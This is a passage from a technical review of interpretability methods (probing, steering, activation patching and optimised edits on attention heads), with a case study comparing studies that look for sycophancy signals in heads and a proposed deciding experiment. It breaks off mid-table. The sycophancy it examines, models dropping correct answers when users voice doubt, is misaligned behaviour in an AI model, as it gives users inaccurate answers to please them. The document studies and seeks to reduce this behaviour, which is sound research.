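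When Wu and colleagues applied DAS across GPT-2, patching one direction in the residual stream entering layer 8 produced the expected answer 11% of the time. The rate was 48% for the layer's attention output and 69% for the residual stream after the layer, so attention in that layer seems to add much of the information about name position. But no single head in the layer scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. These percentages count only changed answers, so each head may still shift the logits a little. Before concluding that a head is unused, a researcher should check the logit difference and patch the head together with others in its layer.

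## What steering a head and moving its activations can show

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while the model runs. If steering a head along a direction linked to some property changes the model's behaviour to match, researchers often conclude that the head encodes the property. *IDEEA* (2026), which proposes a steering method, claims that heads whose probes score near chance have no meaningful representation of a concept, while heads with accurate probes clearly encode it. It therefore steers only heads with accurate probes, and warns that steering the others would make the model less useful without changing the target behaviour. This can be tested by steering randomly chosen heads, which should work poorly if the argument is right.

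### Inference-time intervention

The argument grew out of inference-time intervention, a method that Li and colleagues built on their truthfulness probes. They ranked the 1,024 heads of LLaMA 7B by probe accuracy and kept the best ones. At every token of the model's answer, they replaced each chosen head's output z_h with

z_h + α σ_h θ_h

Here θ_h is a direction of length 1, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength of the push. The paper used 48 heads and α = 15, and took the direction from the mean difference in head outputs between true and false answers.

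Fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always declined to comment would be perfectly truthful. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The table compares several ways of steering the original LLaMA 7B.

| Heads steered | Direction | Score |
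|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% |
| Best by probe accuracy | Random | 31.2% |
| Best by probe accuracy | Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Best by probe accuracy | Mean difference | 42.3% |
| All | Mean difference | 35.4% |

The direction clearly matters, and steering a selection of heads works better than steering all of them. But none of these comparisons includes steering an equal number of randomly chosen heads, which would be necessary to infer what the selected heads encode from the effects of steering them. Li and colleagues don't draw that inference, and they say they make no claims about mechanistically understanding what the method does to the model's representations.

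The formula also limits what the method could show. After the output projection, the steered head contributes

W_O^h z_h + α σ_h W_O^h θ_h

and the second term is the same for every question. Li and colleagues point out that one can store it permanently in the layer's constant terms. The later layers would receive exactly the same push if z_h contained no information about truthfulness at all. A change in behaviour therefore shows that later layers respond to this vector, not that the head normally sends it.

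The push is also very large, at 15 standard deviations. Along any direction, the variance of a head's outputs is at least π(1 − π) times the squared gap between the averages for true and false answers, where π is the share of true answers. About 44% of the answers in TruthfulQA are true, so the gap can't exceed about two standard deviations. The push is more than seven times that, so the model may respond in ways that it never does on ordinary text.

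Nor is the direction that reads a property best usually the best one to push along. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ m

Here m is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w_λ is a probe that corrects for noise. As λ grows, it approaches the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at steering strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21–64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, though some directions between them did better than either.

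Sadeghi and Becker did not steer single heads, but Li and colleagues also found that steering with the probe weights worked less well than steering with the mean difference. This may be because some of a probe's weights only cancel noise.

### Optimised edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran the missing comparison with random heads in Alpaca 7B. They used the same data and kind of steering vector as Li and colleagues, but steered only 16 heads at a time. They tested the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and 16 random sets of heads, each at a range of strengths. Steering the probe-selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

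Wang and Veitch noticed that the choice of head and the steering vector both come from the same activations, so this result may be weaker evidence than it seems that the selected heads encode truthfulness. Where a probe performs at chance, the estimated mean difference may be mostly noise. Steering a random head might therefore fail because the vector is bad, rather than because the head is the wrong place to intervene.

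To find out, they searched for the best possible edit at each location. They paired truthful and false answers to the same question, which gave 6,560 training pairs, and trained the edit to make the truthful answer more likely relative to the false one. Let g be the increase in the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The training loss on a pair is

(g − 1 / (2τ))²

Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to targets for g from 5 down to 1. A g of 5 multiplies the ratio by about 148.

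In each edited layer, the edit adds the following vector to the residual stream:

(a · z) Σ_h W_O^h b_h

Here z is all the layer's head outputs joined end to end, and training sets a and b_h. The vector b_h corresponds to the steering direction for head h, and a · z makes the strength of the edit depend on the current text. Wang and Veitch restrict the edit to certain heads by setting b_h to zero for all the others.

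They first trained an edit that could use every head, as a benchmark for the restricted edits. It achieved a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than the original steering method. Edits at the 16 probe-selected heads did about as well. Edits at the random sets often did too, although the same sets had appeared useless with the original vectors.

They then sampled 24 heads at random and trained an edit for each one alone. Five of these edits matched the benchmark, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. If the 24 are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of heads where an edit can match the benchmark is about 7% to 42%, or roughly 70 to 430 of the model's 1,024 heads. Truthfulness is very unlikely to be localised to one head if editing any one of so many heads works this well.

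The result shows that controlling truthfulness through a head and the head encoding truthfulness are separate properties, though the common argument treats them as one. A researcher can control truthfulness through a head if its output projection can write a vector that later layers respond to. The head encodes truthfulness only if its ordinary output varies with truthfulness. If a head had the same output on every text, no probe could decode anything from it, but a researcher could still use it to write any vector within the 128 dimensions that its projection reaches.

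However, the single-head edits can also use information from other heads. Only b_h is confined to the chosen head, while a covers all 32 heads in the layer. Training can therefore adjust 128 numbers that determine what the edit writes and 4,096 that determine when and how strongly it writes. An edit at a random head could read truthfulness from another head with an accurate probe and write only to the random head. Wang and Veitch mention the option of a constant strength, but they chose the flexible version because they wanted the best possible edit. Repeating the experiment with a constant strength would show how much the random-head results depend on the other heads.

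The probe-selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, though a smaller one than with the original vectors. These scores compare the probabilities of fixed answers, some of which the model would almost never write by itself. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" rather than in what it generates, but they caution that the scores are not rigorous evidence of this. The heads also aren't all interchangeable, since 19 of the 24 single-head edits fell short of the benchmark. Choosing heads by probe accuracy also clearly helped when steering this model with simple vectors.

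That practical advantage may not extend to other tasks. On a synthetic reasoning task in *ChainSearch* (2026), choosing heads by how well their outputs separate the classes was not consistently better than choosing them at random. The paper also includes a simple control, reversing the steering vector. If a direction represents correct reasoning, steering the opposite way should worsen performance, but neither sign was consistently better. In models that process images, researchers can steer heads by forcing their attention towards one part of a picture. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports that random heads can steer these models too, and always compares steering scores with those of random sets of heads.

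An earlier study, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap for stored facts. It used activation patching to locate 652 facts among the MLP layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then edited one layer at a time to make the model state something false. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. But the edits had average scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. The patching results were more closely related to success when Hase and colleagues redesigned the edit to match what patching measures. Even then, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing layers by the patching results.

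### What optimisation adds

One objection is that an optimised edit tests something other than the head's original signal. Training may add behaviour to the model that the head never produced, and success at random heads would then be weak evidence about what the probe-selected heads normally do. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) provide the best evidence for this objection in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where they compare learned interventions with copying the whole residual stream at a token from a donor run.

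Let Δ be the difference between the donor's stream and the original, and let w describe how fast the logit difference changes with each coordinate. If the response is roughly linear, copying the whole stream changes the logit difference by w · Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

(w · d)(d · Δ)

These effects sum to w · Δ over a full set of perpendicular directions. But copying along one direction can have a larger effect than copying everything if the other directions have opposite effects. For example, suppose Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 2). Copying everything has no effect because the donor differs only in a coordinate that doesn't affect the logit difference. Copying along (1, 1)/√2 changes the logit difference by 2, and copying along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −2. A method that searches for the largest effect will pick (1, 1)/√2, even though Δ has no effect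 on the model's output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites they tested, across 78 tasks in six small models. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent. At those 16,489 sites, copying only along the learned direction moved the output significantly further than copying the whole stream did. In one film review, copying the whole stream at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5 0.5B produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while copying only along the learned direction produced 86%.

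The excess came largely from the training objective. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of copying the whole stream, the resulting effects stayed close to that target. Mean-difference directions, which involve no such training, also stayed close on most tasks. Holding the later attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total excess, so the learned directions often worked by changing where later heads attended.

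They also point out that, in a result Makelov and colleagues regarded as genuine, patching one direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream changed 74.8% of answers, while patching the whole stream at the same place changed only 54.8%. So a direction may carry the right information and still have an inflated effect.

These experiments copied parts of the stream between runs rather than adding vectors to heads, and Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their numbers don't carry over to steering. At the 4,300 sites where copying the whole stream had no detectable positive effect, the learned effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the total. So the study is stronger evidence that optimisation exaggerates effects than that it creates large ones from nothing. However, Wang and Veitch's edit has more freedom to create large effects, because it isn't limited to differences between two ordinary runs.

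An optimised edit doesn't show what a head encodes, whether the head was picked at random or has an accurate probe. A shift of 15 standard deviations along the mean difference is hardly more natural than an optimised edit. To be evidence for a particular head, steering should work better there than at random heads in the same layer, when the vectors are found by the same method and have the same side effects on neutral text. If swapping the head's whole output between matched prompts has no effect, successful steering shows only how later layers respond to the added vector.

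Unsuccessful steering is also weak evidence. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derived steering vectors from pairs of prompts with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then tested whether steering alone could make three models follow the instruction. Including the instruction in the prompt worked better than every steering method tested. The models can evidently process these instructions, so a failed vector doesn't show that they lack the relevant information.

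### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Swapping a head's output between prompts keeps the output within its ordinary range, but may transfer much more than the property under study. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) developed controls for this problem and applied four tests to heads in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and times.

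1. **Necessity.** Set the head's output to zero and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. The damage should be greater for one kind of prompt than for the others.
2. **Decodability.** Train a probe to predict the kind of prompt, or the operation it asks for, from the head's activations.
3. **Same-prompt repair.** Set the output to zero again, then restore the original values at some tokens only. The recovery fraction is the share of the damage that this repairs.
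4. **Cross-prompt transfer.** Copy the head's output from a source prompt into a target prompt that asks for a different operation. If the head carries the operation in a portable form, the model should switch to it.

The transfer test depends on its controls. Suppose the target prompt asks what time it is 2 hours before 5:00, so the correct answer is 3:00. The table lists possible sources.

| Source prompt | Source's answer | Role |
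|---|---|---|
| 2 hours after 5:00 | 7:00 | Main test: 7:00 should overtake 3:00 |
| 3 hours before 10:00 | 7:00 | Same-computation control: if 7:00 gains as much, the patch moves something other than the operation |
| 1 hour after 2:00 | 3:00 | Same-answer control: similar movement suggests a broad or answer-related effect |
| 2 hours before 5:00 | 3:00 | Same-prompt control: nothing should change |

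Quirke also compares patches with random changes of similar size. A patch counts as a transfer only if it changes the model's preferred answer, so a small shift in log-probability isn't enough.

Time arithmetic in Qwen seemed a promising case. Setting five selected heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on time prompts and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. The leading head was head 0 in layer 0. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt reversed 82% of the drop caused by zeroing it, while restoring it at the answer tokens reversed only 6%. The head therefore matters while the model processes the question.

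Quirke then copied this head's output from prompts that add time into prompts that subtract it. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as likely. It rose by 1.338 in the same-computation control, where there was no new operation to transfer, so the first rise does not show that the patch transferred addition. Other candidate answers also became more likely, including ones in an impossible format. The patch evidently moved general information about the source prompt.

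This is unsurprising because the head is in layer 0. It can carry the word "after" or the digits of a time to another position, but no earlier layer has computed an operation for it to pass on. Copying its output across the whole prompt therefore transfers much of the source's wording.

In other cases, the patch did almost nothing or moved the answer the wrong way. The table shows six heads whose output at the prompt tokens repaired most of the damage.

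| Model and prompts | Head | Recovery fraction | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, number properties | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

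The controls also mattered for the last head. Its patch raised the log-probability of the source's answer relative to the correct one by 0.236, but the same-computation control, whose source used the same comparison as the target, raised it by 0.279. When Quirke patched all five selected Mistral heads, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 64.5%. With a same-answer source, it fell from 72.5% to 60.0%. This same-answer control is harder to interpret and less informative than the same-computation control because its source also uses a different comparison, so a successful transfer could lower accuracy there too.

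None of the heads passed all four tests. Decodability was the weakest test for distinguishing the selected heads, because random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as well.

Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, with 25 prompts of each type and without complete confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise. The conclusion depends only on the main test not clearly beating its control.

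### What a failed transfer leaves open

A transfer test can fail because the method can't detect a portable state, so Quirke ran two positive controls. One used a function vector, which is an average activation taken from worked examples that represents a task. Adding such a vector to Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt didn't say which comparison to make. When the prompt asked for the opposite comparison, adding the same vector never worked.

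For the other control, Quirke trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to add and subtract single digits modulo 10, from three different starting points. In one run, the residual stream at the token naming the operation represented it compactly. Adding the mean difference between the operations there made the model switch operations in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control of equal size. The other two models also learned the task perfectly but had no such compact state, so they can't show whether the method would have found one.

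Both controls added a vector to the residual stream, whereas the main experiments replaced the outputs of heads. The controls therefore don't show that replacing a head's output would reveal a portable operation if the head carried one. The function vector is also an example of a false negative. It carries a task from one prompt to another, but it fails when the new prompt states a different task, as all the prompts in the main experiments did.

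A head may carry the operation even if moving its activations to another prompt doesn't change the answer. The target prompt still contains its own instruction, which the other heads can read. If several heads carry the operation, replacing one head's output may not be enough to change the answer. The head's output may also have the intended meaning only when combined with other activations from the source prompt. Or the operation may reach the answer through MLPs or other parts of the residual stream, which the head experiments did not test.

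Quirke also tried to switch the inner operation in problems such as (a + b) × c by adding a residual-stream vector from which a probe could easily decode that operation. Qwen gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 10.9%, so a large effect is unlikely, at least in the direction where adding the vector clearly disturbed the model's output. In the reverse direction, the vector had almost no effect of any kind, so that test can't show whether the model would respond to a stronger push.

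## Sycophancy signals in attention heads, tested step by step

In January 2026, Genadi and colleagues concluded that a few middle-layer heads encode sycophancy. In November, Aamir and Bin Adil searched every head in eight models under stricter controls and did not reproduce this result. Both studies included Llama 3.2 3B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Each study left out different parts of the full sequence of tests.

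### Steering heads in two small models

Genadi and colleagues used TruthfulQA questions to build dialogues with Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The model answered twice in each dialogue, and GPT-4o judged both answers. A dialogue counted as sycophantic if the first answer was right and the second was wrong.

In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and a probe on MLP activations reached 97.3% around layer 10. Always guessing that the model kept its answer would score about 60%. Only a small group of attention heads, in the middle layers, scored high. Genadi and colleagues conclude that the signal is easiest to separate in attention activations, but a head could beat the residual stream probe by at most 0.4 percentage points. More heads scored high when they used small nonlinear networks instead of linear probes, so the small number of heads also depends partly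 on the probe.

They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate, pushing each head's output along its probe's weights. The table shows how often the models replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking the model to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
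| Probe directions in heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe directions in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions in the stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. Gemma would then have abandoned its answer on 35 of the 86 questions it first answered correctly, and on 31 of 90 with steering. That drop of about 6 points could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 7. In Llama the counts would be 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, a drop of nearly four standard errors. But every other intervention in the table, including random directions, also lowered Llama's rate, so up to nine of the 27 points may come from disturbing the model in any way.

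The same counts suggest that steering affected the two models differently. Gemma gave 18 more correct second answers with steering, but ten of those came from questions it had first answered wrong. Llama's whole gain came from keeping correct first answers that it had abandoned without steering. Steering may therefore have improved Gemma's second answers in general, without making the model much more resistant to doubt.

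Reversing the push made Gemma more sycophantic, which a general disturbance would not explain. Steering also reduced sycophancy on other question sets, by varying amounts. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%, but the truthful system prompt lowered Llama's rate just as much. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's rate fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%, while Llama's fell from 53.4% to 46.7%.

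Genadi and colleagues compared probe directions with random directions but did not compare the chosen heads with random heads. Wang and Veitch showed with optimised edits that steering a model from a head can work well even if that head's own output carries no signal.

Their comparison of linear and nonlinear probes doesn't show whether the extra heads matter. They found that steering along the nonlinear probe's final-layer weights worked less well in Gemma than steering along a linear probe's weights. But the nonlinear probe's final layer takes the probe's own hidden units as input, so its weights don't describe a direction in the head's output.

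### Whether the second answer was already in the text

Genadi and colleagues do not say which token they read the activations from, so their probes may simply have detected an apology in the second answer.

Several details suggest that the text already included the second answer when the activations were recorded. The paper's two example dialogues, one sycophantic and one not, have the same question, first answer and expression of doubt, so all activations before the second answer would be identical. If the training data contained such pairs, the probes must have used activations from a token in the second answer. The pair may be only an illustration, though, because a model that always picks its most likely next token would give only one second answer to the same prompt.

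The attention analysis also uses dialogues that include the reply. It compares how much the tokens of the apology and the second answer attend to earlier parts of the dialogue in the 32 heads with the most accurate probes and the 32 with the least accurate. The first group attends mostly to the user's doubt and the apology. Genadi and colleagues adapt their steering method from Li and colleagues, who read activations at the end of a complete answer.

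The probe scores also fit this explanation. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes on four reasoning models predicted sycophancy with 55–68% accuracy at the last token of the prompt, where chance was 50%. Accuracy rose to 73–78% at the end of the sentence in which the model's reasoning committed to the user's suggestion. The paper concludes from the lower scores that the bias was not already present at the prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because 68% is well above chance and a linear probe can miss information. But the lower scores do make 99.6% accuracy before the reply look implausible.

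So the second answer was probably in the text, though this isn't clear from the paper. If it was, the high scores show that some heads register a reversal that has already happened, not that they help cause it.

The attention patterns don't show whether a head affects the model's output. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a layer 26 head whose attention shifts more than any other head's when the prompt includes a persona that invites sycophancy, but removing this head barely changes the output. A head that attends strongly to the user's doubt or the model's apology could have just as little effect.

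### Eight models read before the second answer

Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this ambiguity by reading at the last token of the prompt. They used five wordings for each of four types of objection, but showed a model only one wording of each type per question.

Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answer, if any, the model finally settled on. A "flip" is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, so withdrawing an answer without giving another did not count. The judge agreed with a human reader, one of the paper's authors, on 81% of 200 sampled answers. All the samples came from two of the smallest models, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge handles answers from the larger ones.

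Aamir and Bin Adil adopted the strict validation in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) after a false positive. They first fitted a direction to 26 flips and 26 holds (dialogues in which the model kept its answer) from 13 questions. The direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on those same dialogues, and scores were between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. When they held out whole questions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. The model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, has a residual stream with 1,536 dimensions, so almost any labelling of 52 dialogues looks separable.

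Their larger study again held out whole questions. They set the threshold for the best head using the highest score from each shuffled search, so that chance alone would exceed it one time in 20.

| Model | Questions with both outcomes | Best stream AUROC | Best head AUROC | Threshold for best head | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 of 336 |
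| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 of 336 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 of 576 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 of 784 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 of 1,920 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 of 512 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 of 672 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 of 1,024 |

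Only the three largest models have a stream score of at least 0.70, the standard Aamir and Bin Adil set in advance for a usable direction. These models also have the clearest results for heads. In Qwen2.5 3B, three heads pass by a small margin, but they are in layers 2, 29 and 35, with no obvious connection. If the eight searches were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one passed by luck.

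Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the heads contain no signal that the stream lacks. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the heads carry no signal, because the best heads in the larger models beat chance.

They nevertheless recorded the three largest models as failures at head level, because they had also fixed a second threshold in advance, which required each head to exceed the mean of its own shuffled scores by two standard deviations. For the best head in Qwen2.5 7B, this threshold was 0.924, well above the 0.821 that the best of all 784 heads had to beat. No head can score higher than the maximum in any one shuffle, so we would expect the threshold for a single head to be the lower of the two, but it was the higher one for 150 heads in this model.

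Aamir and Bin Adil explain that the shuffled scores of many heads are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. A few extreme scores inflate the standard deviation and push the threshold so high that real scores rarely reach it. They checked whether the best head was inactive, which could have made its scores erratic, but its output vector was about twice as long as the median head's. They recommend dropping the second threshold and using only the one based on maxima, which seems right.

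### High scores in layer 0

A more serious problem is that many layer-0 heads exceeded their own thresholds. These heads can only mix token embeddings, so they can't carry the result of any decision about whether to give way. In Qwen2.5 7B, 57.1% of layer-0 heads passed, compared with 25.0% of heads in the middle third of the layers. In Qwen2.5 14B, 22.5% of layer-0 heads passed, and in Llama 3.1 8B, 21.9% did. If the scores were normally distributed, about 2% would pass by chance.

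The likely cause is the wording of the objections. Each question appears only once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always involve different types. Across the eight models, none of the 1,499 matched pairs shared a type. If a model flips more often in response to one type, a probe can predict the outcome from the objection's wording.

The effect could be large. For Qwen2.5 7B, Aamir and Bin Adil compared plain doubt with expressions of distress. On 64 questions, the model flipped in response to only one of the two, and on 49 of those it was plain doubt. A classifier that only recognised the type of objection would order 77% of these pairs correctly, about the same as the stream's AUROC of 0.778. This is one of six comparisons, and the others may be more balanced. The imbalance also doesn't determine probe scores on its own, since it was nearly as large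 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the stream reached only 0.632.

The threshold from the shuffles can't correct for this, because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and outcome. The 12 heads in Qwen2.5 7B may carry information about a coming reversal, or they may just distinguish "Are you sure?" from "That answer really upsets me".

Aamir and Bin Adil tried to rule this out by fitting a separate direction for each type of objection, this time without matching questions. They argue that these separate directions should be nearly unrelated if the main direction only detected the type. All 46 cosine similarities between them were positive, ranging from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5 7B. But the separate directions share another confound, because questions that are hard under one type are usually hard under the others. Their similarity to the main direction (0.28 to 0.81 across the models) is better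 evidence, since the main direction controls for the question. Even so, the main and separate directions were fitted partly to the same dialogues, so shared noise would produce some similarity.

A simpler check is to predict the outcome from the type and wording of the objection alone and compare the AUROC with 0.840.

### Removing the direction from the stream

Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction from the residual stream at three points in every layer and repeated the dialogues on new questions. They compared only questions where the model's first answer was correct both with and without the removal.

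| Model | Stream AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before removal | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the flip rate fell by about a quarter. The model also withdrew its answer slightly less often (1.5% instead of 2.0%), so avoiding the question does not explain the drop. This is evidence that something along the direction affects whether the model gives way, but it is one positive result in one model.

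Aamir and Bin Adil take the three results to mean that a direction's probe score predicts whether removing it will matter. Three models are too few to establish that. The smallest model was meant to be a negative control, but its interval includes −4.8, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. Removing random directions with similar variance from Qwen2.5 7B itself would have been a better control. Llama's interval does exclude an effect of that size. But in the software used for this test, about 13% of Llama's responses fell into repetition loops, with and without the removal, compared with less than 1% in the software used for ordinary runs.

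Removing the direction doesn't resolve the problem with wording either. If the direction helps the model identify the kind of objection the user made, removing it could weaken the objection's influence and reduce flips. The test also provides no evidence specific to heads, because Aamir and Bin Adil fitted the direction to the residual stream.

### Which tests each study ran

| Test | Genadi and colleagues | Aamir and Bin Adil |
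|---|---|---|
| Baseline from wording or layer 0 | None | High scores in layer 0, no wording baseline |
| Both outcomes on the same question | Only in an example | Yes, but the type of objection always differs |
| Chance threshold for the best head | None | Passed in the three largest models, narrowly in a fourth |
| Positive control | None | AUROC of 1.000 for detecting an objection |
| Label decodable in the stream | 99.6% accuracy | AUROC of at least 0.70 in three models |
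| Following the head's own direction into the stream | None | None |
| Gain from the head's contribution | None | None |
| Removing or patching heads | None | None; removed a stream direction |
| Steering | Random directions, no random heads | None |

Without a gain measurement, neither study can show that a high-scoring head added any information. Genadi and colleagues' residual stream probes were highly accurate in early layers, so many of the middle-layer heads may have been copying a label already present in the stream.

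Llama 3.2 3B is the most revealing comparison because it appears in both studies. Genadi and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between its heads than in Gemma, and steering halved its sycophancy rate. Aamir and Bin Adil found no head above the chance threshold. Both findings can be true, because heads may carry a signal of a reversal once the model has started writing it, while none carries a detectable signal at the end of the prompt that predicts it. Steering those heads could still reduce sycophancy.

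The two studies differ in more than reading position. Genadi and colleagues compared dialogues about different questions, so their probes could also use question difficulty, a cue that Aamir and Bin Adil's matching removes. The studies also differed in their questions (misconceptions versus trivia), their metrics (accuracy versus AUROC) and their interventions (adding vectors to heads versus removing a direction from the residual stream). Any of these differences could contribute to the disagreement, and Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that their data can't settle it.

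### Studies that intervened on heads

Other researchers have run the missing interventions, though on somewhat different forms of sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) patched single heads in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. The study used multiple-choice science questions and started the model's reply with "I believe the answer is (", so the next token had to name an option. This fixes the reading position and keeps the second answer out of the text.

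When the user named a wrong answer, a few heads before layer 17 carried that opinion to the last token. Removing a small set of them eliminated most of the sycophancy in Llama and left accuracy without an opinion almost unchanged. Eight of the ten most important heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer instead of naming its letter, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to that question contained information about the original correct answer, and replacing their output made that answer more likely. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer.

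That is the closest existing test of the disputed claim, but it tests something slightly different. The replacement outputs came from the end of the first prompt, before the model had answered, so the two prompts differ in both the model's first answer and the user's doubt. Either could explain the effect. Chen and colleagues also kept only questions on which the model gave way, so the experiment shows which heads matter when the model gives way, but not what differs when it holds firm.

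*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranked heads by the length of W_O^h μ, where μ is the difference in a head's average output between prompts where the user states a wrong opinion and prompts where the user states a correct one. This length measures how much the head's contribution to the residual stream differs between the two kinds of prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, Pandey set the top-ranked heads that also respond to false statements to zero. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70%. These heads evidently help the model resist sycophancy, so a probe on a sycophancy-related head could be detecting resistance rather than compliance. Pandey also compared these heads with random heads whose output projections were equally large, a control that both disputed studies lack. All the prompts had a single turn, so the experiment doesn't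 cover cases where a model abandons an answer it has already given.

A removal test is easy to add to a probe search. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a method that ranks heads by how well probes separate grounded replies from sycophantic ones, then tests the top 24 for sycophancy and keeps only those whose removal reduces it. The probes are applied to the replies, so they can't predict a reply before it is written, but the removal test filters out heads that only reflect what the model wrote.

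### An experiment that would decide between them

The deciding experiment should use Llama 3.2 3B, where the two studies conflict, and Qwen2.5 7B, where Aamir and Bin Adil found the strongest signal. It needs dialogues with the same question and the same type of objection but different outcomes.

1. Ask each question with all 20 wordings instead of four. Qwen2.5 7B first answered 345 of the questions correctly, so this would give 6,900 dialogues. Every wording should ask the model to reconsider, because Aamir and Bin Adil found that models often responded to the framing of the objection when it didn't.
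2. Compare flips and holds within each question and type. Weight the dialogues so that each wording counts equally often as a flip and as a hold.
3. Record every head and the stream at two tokens in the same dialogues: the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second answer.
4. Choose heads on half of the questions and test them on the other half. They should beat the threshold from shuffled searches, the best layer-0 head and a classifier that sees only the wording.
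5. For the heads that pass at the end of the prompt, measure the gain from each head's contribution and follow its mean difference through later layers.
6. Patch those heads, singly and together, between dialogues with the same question and type but opposite outcomes, in both directions. Use donors with the same outcome and random heads of similar output size as controls.

For the patching step, every second answer should start with the same neutral words, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise the model can attend to the objection again at each new token, and the effect of a patch at the end of the prompt may fade before the answer appears. The researcher then reads and patches activations at the last of these words, and checks that the fixed opening hasn't changed how often the model gives way to the objection. All runs should use full numerical precision, since Aamir and Bin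 Adil found that lower precision changed about one label in ten.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Heads score high only after the second answer | Genadi and colleagues' probes detected a reversal already in the text |
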